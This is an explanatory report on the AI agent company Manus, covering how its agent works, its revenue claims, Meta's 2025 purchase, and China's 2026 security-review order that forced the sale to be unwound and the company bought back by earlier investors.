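# Manus's funding round after its forced separation from Meta

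## What is Manus, and why did Meta buy it?

On 8 October 2026, Butterfly Effect, the Singapore-based company that makes the AI agent Manus, announced a funding round of more than $500 million led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had bought the company in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more, but the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April 2026. Manus said in August that it would operate independently again, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

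Most coverage uses "Manus" for both the company and its agent. The company started in China in 2022, three years before the agent came out, and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025.

### What the agent does

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question with text, an agent completes a task and delivers the result, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a working website.

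A writer at the United Nations University (UNU) tried Manus on a research question about Llama 4, a language model that Meta had just released. The writer asked for a critical analysis covering concerns about Meta's approach to releasing the model openly, whether its test results were trustworthy, how to get two of its versions, and why a third existed only in a blog post. Within seconds, Manus opened a virtual browser session and began going through research papers, developer forums, blogs and news articles, while an on-screen to-do list changed as the work went on. The writer left to get a coffee, and a detailed report was ready about fifteen minutes later.

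Manus works through its to-do list in a loop. The language model reads the request, writes a plan and names an action, such as opening a page or running a short program. Ordinary software performs that action on a virtual computer, a temporary machine in a data centre that serves only this task. The software returns the result to the model as text, the model picks the next action, and the loop runs until the list is done. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It controls what the model sees at each step, which tools it can use and the order of steps. *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025) quotes an early user, Yong Qian, who described a similar process in which Manus makes a list, works through it one item at a time, fixes what goes wrong and asks the user when it needs new instructions.

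The harness is the part that Butterfly Effect builds itself. Ji Yichao, the company's chief scientist, wrote in March 2025 that the product ran on Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and on fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A year later the models still came from other companies, and SiliconANGLE's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI agent developer Manus* (2026) names Anthropic as one of the suppliers.

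Suppliers bill for these models by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Manus reported that by mid-December 2025 its agent had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created more than 80 million virtual computers. That is about 1.8 million tokens per virtual computer, or roughly the text of a dozen novels, though the average is crude because a single job may use several machines. Usage on this scale helps explain why an agent costs so much more to run than a chatbot. The model rereads much of the task's history at every step, and the supplier charges for the rereading, though often at a discount.

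### From Monica to Manus

Xiao Hong, who also goes by Red, founded Butterfly Effect. Its Chinese affiliate, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, dates from April 2022, according to *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The company's main product before Manus was Monica, a 2023 browser extension that let people use several companies' language models through one interface to translate, summarise and draft text. Manus later followed the same approach of building Butterfly Effect's software on other companies' models. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly offered about $30 million for the company, and Xiao declined.

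Manus has two other co-founders. Ji, known as Peak, wrote a web browser for the iPhone while still at school and started his own company in 2012, with money from the Chinese venture firms ZhenFund and HSG (then Sequoia China). Zhang Tao, who ran the product side, had been a product manager at ByteDance, according to the AI-generated company profiles that accompany Caixin's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025). The team began work on Manus in October 2024 and took some inspiration from Cursor, an American coding tool. Most of the engineers worked in China, but their customers would be elsewhere because the agent depended on American models that were not available in China.

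Manus opened on 6 March 2025 to people with an invitation code. A demonstration video of the agent screening CVs and analysing stocks drew more than a million views within twenty hours. Resellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand platform, asked as much as 100,000 yuan (about $13,800) for a code. The agent achieved leading scores on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning.

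People who got access to Manus were less sure about it. Derya Unutmaz, who researches cancer immunotherapy, told Rai and colleagues that its results were of great quality but took longer than those of Deep Research, OpenAI's rival agent. Other users complained that Manus crashed halfway through tasks, probably because the company was short of computing power, and some found factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called Manus "a half-finished product" and suspected that the company wanted to be first in order to attract investors.

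Butterfly Effect had raised a little over $10 million by Chinese press accounts, and its backers included ZhenFund, HSG and the internet company Tencent. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, then led a $75 million round at a valuation of about $500 million, and its partner Chetan Puttagunta joined the board. Caixin dates the round to April 2025, while Manus writes that it raised the money before its launch. The company probably dates its launch later in the spring than the invitation-only opening, because in mid-December it announced a revenue milestone "eight months after launch", which would also put the launch in April.

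The US Treasury began an inquiry in May into the investment by Benchmark, an American firm, and John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, publicly attacked the firm for subsidising a rival in AI (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*). The founders had already kept some distance from the Chinese state by turning down investment offers from local governments in China, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025).

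Zhang said in June that the company had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, and the three founders went too. The company relocated around 40 core technical staff from its Chinese workforce of about 120 and laid off the rest. It also closed its Chinese social media accounts, blocked access from mainland China and shelved a Chinese version of Manus that it had planned with Alibaba's Qwen team. A separate Singapore company, also called Butterfly Effect, took over the product outside China. However, the Beijing company remained registered in China, so the break was not complete. In December 2025 Manus counted 105 staff across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and was about to open an office in Paris.

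### Revenue before the sale

On 17 December 2025 Manus reported annual recurring revenue (ARR) of more than $100 million and a revenue run rate of more than $125 million. Both are projections, because Manus did not have a full year of accounts to publish. ARR projects current subscription income over a year, so a company that earns $1 million a month from subscriptions has an ARR of $12 million. The revenue run rate projects all current income, including fees for extra usage, so it can be higher. On those figures, about a fifth of Manus's income came from something other than subscriptions.

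Neither number is money the company has earned. Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025) reports that Manus generated $125 million in revenue in 2025, but that figure is its annual run rate, not its sales for the year. Manus would have needed twelve months at December's pace to earn that much, and its main product had existed for less than ten months and had been growing for much of that time. Its actual revenue for the year must have been well below $125 million.

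Annual subscriptions paid in advance can also inflate the run rate. Suppose a customer pays $240 in March for twelve months. The company earns $20 of that in March. If it counts the whole $240 as March income and multiplies by twelve, that customer appears to be worth $2,880 a year. Ji and Xiao raised this problem in August 2025, at an event in Singapore where they gave the run rate as $90 million. Xiao said that a faulty calculation could have pushed the figure above $120 million, as zhangxinyue reports. The company deserves some credit for volunteering the lower number, though no outside auditor has published a check of either.

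The August and December figures suggest that Manus's growth was uneven. The company claimed to have grown more than 20% a month since it released version 1.5 in October. If that rate applies to the run rate, the December figure of $125 million implies about $87 million in mid-October, slightly less than the August figure. Sales seem to have been roughly flat for two months before rising sharply. Anna Fang of ZhenFund also dated the rapid growth from the October update. Manus claimed to be the fastest startup in the world to go from nothing to $100 million, but did not list the companies it had compared itself with.

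### The purchase

Meta and Manus announced the sale on 29 December 2025. Neither gave a price, and Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Meta, also left the terms out of its *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*. The available figures come from unnamed people close to the deal. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reports a valuation of more than $2 billion and an agreement reached in about ten days. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported a purchase price of $2.5 billion plus a $500 million retention pool, which is money paid to employees for staying on. Much of the difference between the "$2 billion" and "$3 billion" in headlines comes from whether they include that pool.

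Meta paid $2.5 billion, five times Manus's valuation in Benchmark's round eight months earlier and about twenty times its revenue run rate. But Manus had reportedly been seeking new investment at a valuation of about $2 billion when Meta approached it, and one of its investors told Caixin the price was neither too high nor too low. The AI-generated summary on Caixin's page lists four other conceivable buyers. According to the summary, Google and OpenAI had different priorities, and Microsoft and xAI would have had trouble getting regulators to approve a deal above $500 million. The summary also gives October or November as the date of Meta's first contact and mid-December as the date of the decision. If those dates are right, Manus published its revenue milestone at about the time its owners agreed to sell.

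Meta gave broad reasons for the purchase in its announcement, carried by Fierce Network. It promised to keep selling Manus and to build it into Meta's consumer and business products, including Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The more specific reasons have to do with what Meta lacked at the time. It was spending enormous sums on data centres and had few AI products that anyone paid for. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms buys Manus to bolster its agentic AI skillset* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama models had a reputation for trailing those of OpenAI and Google. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to catch up.

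Manus had paying customers and a harness that worked with other companies' models, so by buying it Meta could sell an agent without waiting for its own models to improve. Alexandr Wang, the head of the new division, came close to giving this reason. In a post that Neowin reproduces, he praised the Manus team for exploring the "capability overhang of today's models", meaning abilities that existing models already have but few products use.

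The other attraction was Meta's own customers. Almost all of Meta's income comes from advertising, and millions of small businesses manage their advertisements with its tools. Constellation Research's *Meta hopes to accelerate its AI agent plans with Manus acquisition* connects the deal with Zuckerberg's prediction in July 2025 that every business would soon have its own AI, just as it has an e-mail address. On an earnings call on 28 January 2026, according to Meta's transcript, Zuckerberg described Manus as a tool that a significant number of businesses already paid for, and said that Meta would integrate "that kind of thing" into its advertising and business software. Neither he nor the finance chief, Susan Li, had mentioned Manus in their prepared comments, which is unsurprising given that its $2.5 billion price was equal to about 2% of the $115 billion to $135 billion Meta planned in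 capital expenditure for the year.

Xiao said the sale offered "a stronger, more sustainable foundation". Competition probably played a part too. Manus had been early to agents, but by the end of 2025 they were common, and its larger rivals had far more users to sell them to.

A Meta spokesperson said that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" after the transaction and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025). The first commitment meant that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had to give up their stakes (all three were back among the investors in October 2026). The second required little change, because Manus had already closed its service to users in mainland China and let most of its staff there go. These commitments answered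 American critics such as Cornyn but did nothing to satisfy officials in Beijing, who might object to the technology and engineers leaving in the first place.

### What Meta did with Manus

At first, little changed for customers. Manus told them that subscriptions would continue through its own app and website and that the company would stay in Singapore. Xiao said the sale would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made", but the roughly 100 employees joined Meta's AI organisation.

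Meta's first visible integration of Manus came in February 2026, when it added the agent to Ads Manager, the software businesses use to set up and track ads on Meta's platforms. Advertisers could use it to build reports, research audiences and analyse campaigns. Search Engine Land's *Meta adds Manus AI tools into Ads Manager* reported that all advertisers could open Manus from the Tools menu and that some saw pop-ups urging them to try it. Social Media Today described the same pop-up from a screenshot by the app researcher Ahmed Ghanem.

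These reports come from the trade press, but they agree with the two companies' own statements. Zuckerberg had announced the plan on the January call. According to PPC Land's *Manus AI lands inside Meta Ads Manager changing how advertisers work* (2026), the menu entry led to a page in a section of Manus's own website for Meta's customers, with tracking codes that marked the visitor as coming from Ads Manager. In February, then, the integration seems to have been mostly a link from Meta's software to a separate product, rather than a rebuilding of either.

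Advertisers disagreed about its value. Austen Allred, the founder of an AI training business, had struggled for six months with the programming interfaces that software uses to pull data from advertising platforms, and was delighted to hand the job to Manus. Another user replied that the interface could already do everything Manus did. A third, John Goldman, said that after he had run it for a couple of days, it attributed customers' phone calls to an advertisement that contained no phone number. A handful of social media posts cannot establish an error rate, but Goldman's example shows the kind of mistake that would matter to a business deciding where to spend its budget.

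The addition of Manus to Ads Manager is well supported, but its reported addition to WhatsApp Business, Meta's messaging app for companies, is unconfirmed. Neither company's December announcement mentions WhatsApp Business, and when Zuckerberg spoke in January about integrating Manus, he mentioned only the advertising and business management tools. Meta did say it planned to add Manus to Meta AI, which runs inside WhatsApp but is a different product from WhatsApp Business.

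### When the deal closed

Some later coverage suggests that Meta never completed the purchase. Barbarino (2026), in *China Blocks Meta's Planned $2B Manus AI Acquisition*, calls the deal "planned" when it was already four months old. The confusion began in the last days of December 2025, when Bloomberg wrote that Meta had "agreed to buy" Manus and The Decoder still described what would happen once the deal closed. The Associated Press, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Meta had "closed the deal", a phrase that journalists also use when the parties have only reached an agreement. Manus put "Manus is now part of Meta" at the top of its website.

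O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), which the law firm wrote for clients in May, states that the transaction closed in December 2025 and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. It is the strongest public evidence that the deal was completed. The exact closing day is uncertain, but the wording of the first reports suggests the very end of the month. Later events fit this account. Zuckerberg discussed "the Manus acquisition" with investors as complete in January, and Meta was promoting the product to its advertisers in February. When the Chinese order came on 27 April, Meta had owned Manus for about four months, and complying meant giving back a company whose staff already worked for Meta.

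## How could China undo the sale of a company based in Singapore?

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, issued the order of 27 April. The NDRC houses the office that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The office's rules cover foreign investments made "directly or indirectly" in China and allow it to reverse a deal that has already closed. Lawyers give different explanations of how the rules could cover an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, and the Chinese government has not published its own argument. But the government had practical leverage over both sides, because two of Manus's founders were in China and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

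### From the January assessment to the April order

Soon after Meta and Manus announced the sale, Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade law, called on his personal blog for an investigation into whether the sale had broken China's controls on technology exports. The Financial Times then reported that the Commerce Ministry was assessing whether Manus had needed an export licence for moving its staff and technology to Singapore and for the sale to Meta.

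A commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, confirmed an inquiry on 8 January 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, he said the ministry and other departments would assess whether the acquisition complied with the rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. He did not mention the security review of foreign investments, the procedure that eventually stopped the deal. However, people familiar with the matter said regulators were also looking at possible national security implications, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Reviews Meta’s $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026).

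Observers interpreted the January statement differently. Geopolitechs thought China might not penalise Manus, because the company seemed to have left the country entirely. The consultancy Trivium China expected the government to intervene, as it later recalled in *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*.

In March the NDRC summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. According to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter, officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign direct investment rules and then told them they could not leave China (summarised in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026). They could still travel within the country. Meta responded that the transaction "complied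 fully with applicable law", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

The legal form of this restriction is unclear. A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal directory Chambers, says the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance, not a formal exit ban. The Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter, but two major newspapers reported that the founders had to stay. In August, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to let them travel again after the sale was cancelled, according to the Portuguese broadcaster RTP (*Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, 2026).

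Officials' questions to Xiao and Ji suggest that by March they were looking beyond exports to foreign investment. The inquiry may have been broad from the start. The Takshashila Institution's *China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the NDRC, the Commerce Ministry and the antitrust regulator examined the deal at the same time.

The decision on 27 April was one sentence long. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the review office prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The order cites "laws and regulations" without naming any. It does not mention Meta or Butterfly Effect, describe a risk or give a deadline. Everything else written about the office's reasons is either an inference by lawyers or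 a comment from someone close to the Chinese state.

Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls it the office's first publicly disclosed prohibition. The office may have issued earlier ones, because the rules require it to notify the parties in writing but don't require it to publish its decisions.

### What the Measures require

The office works under the NDRC's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), which took effect on 18 January 2021. The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry jointly head the office, so the ministry's role in the January inquiry is consistent with the later order.

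The Measures require a filing before any foreign investment in the arms industry or near military sites, however small the stake. In many other listed sectors, including energy, finance, "important information technology and Internet products and services" and "key technologies", they require a filing only if the investment bears on national security and gives the foreign investor actual control of the business.

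An investor has actual control if it holds at least 50% of the shares. It also has control with a smaller stake if its votes give it major influence over board or shareholder decisions. The test also covers any other arrangement that gives the investor major influence over matters such as business decisions, staff, finances or technology. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) warns that the last clause could catch minority investors such as venture capital funds.

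Meta bought all of Manus, so it clearly had control. It is less clear whether an AI agent counts as important information technology with a bearing on national security, because the Measures define none of these terms. Shen Ziying, a Beijing lawyer who specialises in such reviews, told a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV that Manus clearly falls within the listed sectors. But lawyers had found the boundaries unclear well before this case. Han, Kang and Liu (2022) told foreign investors in *China's National Security Review* that the regulations were not always clear, especially about the threshold for a review.

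A review has up to three stages:

| Stage | Time limit | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial check | 15 working days from a complete filing | No review needed, or an ordinary review |
| Ordinary review | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, which the office may extend | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

The three stages add up to 105 working days, or about five months, and the parties cannot complete the investment during that time. The review period excludes time the parties spend supplying extra documents, and it starts again if they change their plan. Morgan Lewis says a special review can be extended by at most 60 working days, but the Measures contain no limit.

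Meta reportedly agreed to buy Manus after about ten days of talks, and the deal closed at the end of December. Filing could have delayed the closing until the following summer, and there was a real chance that regulators would then refuse the deal. Asia Times quotes Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, as saying that neither company filed. Meta has said it complied fully with the law. If Zhu is right, that can be true only if the deal did not require a filing, so the companies' defence depends on whether the Measures applied to a sale outside China.

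The Measures provide for reversing a completed investment in several situations, for example when a party obtained clearance with false information or broke its conditions. Meta had no clearance, so the relevant articles are 12 and 16. Under Article 16, if the parties should have filed and did not, the office must order them to file by a deadline. If they refuse, it must order them to sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment. Under Article 12, if the office prohibits an investment after a review and the parties have already completed it, the office sets a deadline for them to sell and restore the earlier situation.

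The lawyer writing for Chambers places the April order under Article 12 because it is a prohibition. The review stages in the Measures all begin with a filing, so this reading would make most sense if Meta or Manus had filed late, perhaps on the office's instructions. Neither company has said it did. Article 12 also calls for a deadline, and the published sentence has none, though the office may have given the parties one privately.

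The penalties in the Measures are otherwise light. A company that fails to file gets a mark on its official credit record, which can lead to sanctions by other agencies, but the Measures impose no fines. Security review decisions are final under Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law, so a company can't challenge one through an administrative appeal or a lawsuit.

### Was this an investment in China?

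Article 2 of the Measures defines foreign investment as activity that foreign investors conduct directly or indirectly in China. Its clause on acquisitions covers the shares or assets of "enterprises in China". Meta is a Delaware company, and Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., which runs Manus, is registered in Singapore. Butterfly Effect's parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*. On paper, therefore, an American company bought a business from owners outside China.

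Trivium China suggested that Beijing might argue either that the original Manus company still had a presence in China, or that the technology should never have left the country and so remained under Chinese jurisdiction. The second argument could also apply to other companies, even those that have closed all their offices in China.

The simpler of the two arguments relies on a continuing presence in China. In an earlier alert on the Measures, O'Melveny explained that an "enterprise in China" is any business located there, wherever its shareholders are. A purchase abroad can therefore require a Chinese review if the target has a Chinese subsidiary.

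Manus seems to have had at least two Chinese businesses. Peng, Shen and Sun (2026), in *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition*, trace the agent to Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, which had a subsidiary in Wuhan. The founder and investors owned Beijing Red Butterfly through companies in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. If Meta bought the company at the top of that structure, it indirectly acquired both Chinese businesses, so officials would not need to argue about where Manus's technology came from.

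However, nobody has published which company Meta bought, and sources disagree about what remained in China by then. Morgan Lewis writes that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese entity. TechNode (2026) reported on the day of the order that Beijing Red Butterfly and Beijing Butterfly Effect were still active, and that Manus had not legally separated its Chinese entities. TechNode is more convincing because it names the companies. Peng and colleagues also write that the Chinese companies kept some minor operations. But if only minor operations remained, their sale would hardly threaten national security. The subsidiaries could be enough to bring the deal within the Measures, but they wouldn't explain why the office prohibited it.

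Peng and colleagues rely mainly on a broader argument, that the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta were a single transaction. They write that Beijing Red Butterfly still held the core business when the group decided in June 2025 to move its headquarters. The group then transferred its key staff and technology abroad in stages, and the owners sold the relocated business to Meta. No single step was a foreign purchase of an important Chinese business, but together they had the same effect, because a business that was in Beijing in early 2025 belonged to an American company by the end of the year.

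This argument relies on the principle of "substance over form", which means judging a series of steps by its overall result. The principle is familiar in investment screening, but the Measures do not mention it. The closest term in the text is "indirectly", and the argument depends on a very broad reading of that word. A Chinese company that moves its assets to Singapore is investing abroad, and China has separate rules for outbound investment.

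The argument also has fewer independent supporters than its frequent appearance in Chinese media suggests. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* shows that Shen, one of the argument's three authors, is also the lawyer the CCTV account interviewed. All three authors are partners at one Beijing law firm.

Other accounts put more weight on Manus's origins. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in the Chambers analysis, reported that engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect developed the early version of Manus and that Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. Zhu Youping said that regulators consider where a company's technology, data and staff come from rather than where it is registered.

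The Chambers analysis turns this into a more careful legal argument, in which China's authority comes from the research and restructuring that took place on its territory, and the sale to Meta only prompted officials to look at them. The lawyer concedes that it is hard to define in advance how much connection is enough. The argument does not specify, for example, how long a company must have been gone before its Chinese origins stop mattering.

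The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, apparently to emphasize that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. The Chambers analysis interprets the word similarly. The "project" remains the same product, made by much the same team, even if the company splits into Chinese and Singaporean entities.

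The word "project" may not be that significant. *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project* (Cheng, 2026), in the state-run China Daily, refers to "the foreign acquisition of the Manus project", which makes Manus the project. Xinhua's version uses "the Manus acquisition project", where the project is the deal itself. On Xinhua's wording, the office was only describing the transaction under review. Either way, the order does not specify which companies, technology, data or staff it covers.

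China did not need to win this argument in court. Morgan Lewis writes that the power to enforce such an order abroad depends on the parties' remaining ties to China, such as the buyer's business there and the founders' families. Both sides in this case had strong ties. Semafor cites the Wall Street Journal's report that Meta was preparing to comply, and suggests that Meta may not have wanted to risk its advertising revenue from China. The American government did not publicly object. Geopolitechs writes that this may be because some American officials had their own doubts about the deal.

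### Export controls and merger control

The Commerce Ministry's January statement pointed to export controls as the most likely basis for action. China publishes a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Morgan Lewis found no specific entries for AI agents, large language models or generative AI, even after the catalogue was updated in July 2025. The entry lawyers cite most often, added in 2020, covers technology for pushing personalised information to users, such as the algorithms that choose what appears in a social media feed.

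The Chambers analysis adds that the catalogue's controls on speech technology and AI interfaces apply only to systems designed for Chinese and China's minority languages. TechNode's statement that core AI algorithms are restricted exports is therefore too broad. To use export controls, the ministry would have had to match particular parts of Manus to an entry in the catalogue and show that those parts had left China without a licence.

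O'Melveny explains that neither export controls nor the rules on data transfers allow the government to reverse a change of ownership, so a finding that Meta or Manus broke the export rules would not have undone the sale. But breaking export controls can be a crime, which gives them an advantage as a threat. Trivium China suggested that Beijing might combine them with the security review if it wanted to send a stronger message. The ministry has not published any finding that either company broke the export rules.

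Merger control would also have been difficult to use. China's antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, can review a deal below the usual size thresholds if there is evidence that it harms competition. O'Melveny notes that such a review is lengthy and that the regulator would have to publish a reasoned decision. Harm to competition would also have been hard to show, since Manus did not serve customers in mainland China and had larger rivals elsewhere.

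The security review avoided all these problems. The office did not need to identify a controlled technology, prove harm to competition or publish its reasons, and the Measures let it act on a completed deal. Lawyers and state-affiliated commentators offer this explanation of Beijing's choice, but it fits the texts of the rules well. The order shows only that the security review office made the decision.

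### The case for the order and the objections to it

Supporters of the order argue that China was losing technology it had helped create. Zhu Fangfei, a policy researcher at Zhejiang University, writes that Manus relied on Chinese engineers and infrastructure to grow. Zhu (2026) also argues that any major economy would strictly review the sale of a business like Manus, because agents can log in to accounts, run code and handle large amounts of company data. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the Commerce Ministry, told CCTV that more companies might copy Manus if the government did nothing.

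The argument is strongest when it concerns people. Most of Manus's early engineers worked in China, and the ones the company valued most moved to Singapore and then joined Meta. Manus's technology is harder to assess. Its models came from Anthropic and Alibaba, so Butterfly Effect was mainly selling its harness and the experience of building it. The harness is useful and possibly important, but buying Manus did not give Meta a leading Chinese language model.

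The claim about data is the weakest. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, infers that officials worried about large volumes of data connected to China, and a columnist quoted by Asia Times says that much of Manus's data came from Chinese users, but neither gives figures. Manus had blocked access from mainland China in mid-2025, and American lawyers had argued that it stored its data outside China.

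The remedy also does little to bring back what China had lost. Article 12 calls for a return to the situation before the prohibited investment, but Manus and its core engineers were already in Singapore by then. The order could separate the company from Meta but could not by itself move it back to Beijing. The order's supporters can reply that keeping Manus out of a large American competitor had value, and that the main purpose was to deter other companies from following Manus, as Zhou Mi's comment implies.

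Critics' most obvious objection is that the regulators published no reasons. A company planning a similar sale cannot tell from the order whether the problem was the technology, the staff, the buyer or the missing filing. The lawyer writing for Chambers replies that the review process gives the parties several chances to make their case. They can consult the office before filing, explain why the investment is safe, change their plan or offer conditions. A prohibition therefore probably means that these talks failed. Zhou Mi also said that regulators had consulted the parties.

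This reply has some force for Meta and Manus but none for anyone else, and the published decision does not show what consultation took place. The same analysis compares the case with that of TikTok, the video app that the United States forced its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell or shut down. Manus's owners had no equivalent of the process in that case, in which Congress published a report explaining the law, ByteDance could challenge it in court, and the Supreme Court explained in detail why it upheld the law.

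Another objection is that the order could apply to almost any company with Chinese roots. Zhu replies that it draws "a clear red line" by requiring core teams in sensitive fields to follow Chinese rules. But the order itself contains no such line, so commentators have had to draw their own. Trivium China warns that if founders cannot tell what counts as a prohibited transfer, they may become overly cautious or leave China earlier.

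Defenders also point out that other governments intervene in foreign deals. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effect on European markets. Authority over foreign companies is therefore not new, but General Electric and Honeywell could check in advance whether they needed approval. The European rules applied to companies with combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least €250 million each within the European Community. The Measures have no comparable figures, and China has not published the links to its territory that it relied on for the Manus order.

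Meta could also complain that the order came four months after it had completed the purchase and begun to integrate the company. But the Measures allowed Meta to consult the office before buying, and the Commerce Ministry announced its inquiry only ten days after the companies announced the sale. The United States has waited far longer to act. In 2020 it ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business after reviewing an acquisition from November 2017.

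Buyers are still exposed after a deal closes, because the Measures set no deadline for reviewing it. A buyer can remove most of that risk by filing for review before closing, but this can delay the deal by five months or more.

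## How was the completed acquisition taken apart?

Meta and Manus took about four months to carry out the April order. They separated their staff and computer systems by early June. In August a group of earlier investors bought Manus back for a reported $2 billion, and Manus deleted data that some of its users had created while Meta owned it. On 1 September it announced that it was independent again. Manus explained the deletion in detail because its customers had to act on it, but most of what is known about the staff and the shares comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters.

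### Separating staff and systems

Bloomberg's *Manus weighs raising US$1 bil to unwind Meta takeover* reported on 21 May that Manus's employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices. Meta had also integrated much of Manus's technology into its own systems, and it was unclear how new owners would remove it.

This goes further than the evidence from February, when the integration with Ads Manager seemed to be mostly a link to Manus's website. Meta may have done more work between February and May, or it may have used Manus where advertisers never saw it. Meta's own employees were using the agent for internal projects.

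Meta blocked Manus and its staff from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to Fan and Griffin's 11 June report, *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Meta's employees could no longer use Manus's tools for internal projects, and the two companies had stopped sharing data. The report relied on anonymous sources and an internal memo seen by Bloomberg. According to the memo, Meta was "sunsetting" Manus, or phasing it out, and staff were to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's systems and not start new ones.

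Meta therefore kept the work that its employees had done with Manus, as customers normally do when they stop using a piece of software. It is harder to tell whether Meta also kept knowledge of how Manus works. The harness was the main thing Butterfly Effect had built, and the two companies had worked together for five months before Meta cut off access. Meta could delete its copies of the code, but its engineers would still remember any design they had studied. Nobody outside the two companies can check how much of the code those engineers saw or whether Meta deleted it. Meta was developing its own agents by the summer, but so were many companies that had never owned Manus, so a resemblance to Manus would prove little.

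The companies separated their employees before they separated their products. In the week of the Bloomberg report, Manus still offered connections to Meta's Ads Manager and Instagram, alongside Gmail and the coding platform GitHub. The Meta connections could survive a change of owner, since Manus already worked with Gmail without belonging to Google. Manus had also kept adding features after the April order, including data from Similarweb, which measures website traffic, and functions from Shopify, which makes software for online shops.

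### Finding a buyer

Reversing the sale required someone to raise about $2 billion. The simplest method in principle was for the former owners to return Meta's money and take back their shares, but Bloomberg reported that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had already received their proceeds, and not every former owner wanted to reinvest.

The founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, made the first attempt. In May, they were discussing a plan to raise about $1 billion from outside investors, at a valuation of at least the $2 billion that Meta had paid, and perhaps to put their own money towards the rest. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, they would then have set up Manus as a Chinese joint venture with the new backers and prepared it for a Hong Kong listing. This would have partly reversed the move to Singapore while still letting the company take investment in US dollars. Some investors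 were interested because they had heard a projection of about $1 billion in revenue for 2026. The plan was at an early stage, and when Fan and Griffin wrote about it again in June, it was unclear whether the talks had advanced much.

By July the reported plan was quite different. Tencent was leading talks with Manus's earlier investors to buy the company at a $2 billion valuation, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site DoNews summarised in *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*. Tencent would become the largest single shareholder without taking control, and Manus would remain an independent company in Singapore. ZhenFund, HSG and the founders would join the purchase, while Benchmark and some other early investors would leave. *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) also presented the purchase as a move by Manus's Chinese backers. A Hong Kong listing was still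 the goal, according to DoNews's headline, but the plan no longer included the Chinese joint venture.

Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported on 12 August that former investors had bought Manus back for $2 billion. A person close to Manus told Caixin that the buyers included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, but not Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder. The same person said Tencent had acquired Benchmark's former stake and become the largest shareholder.

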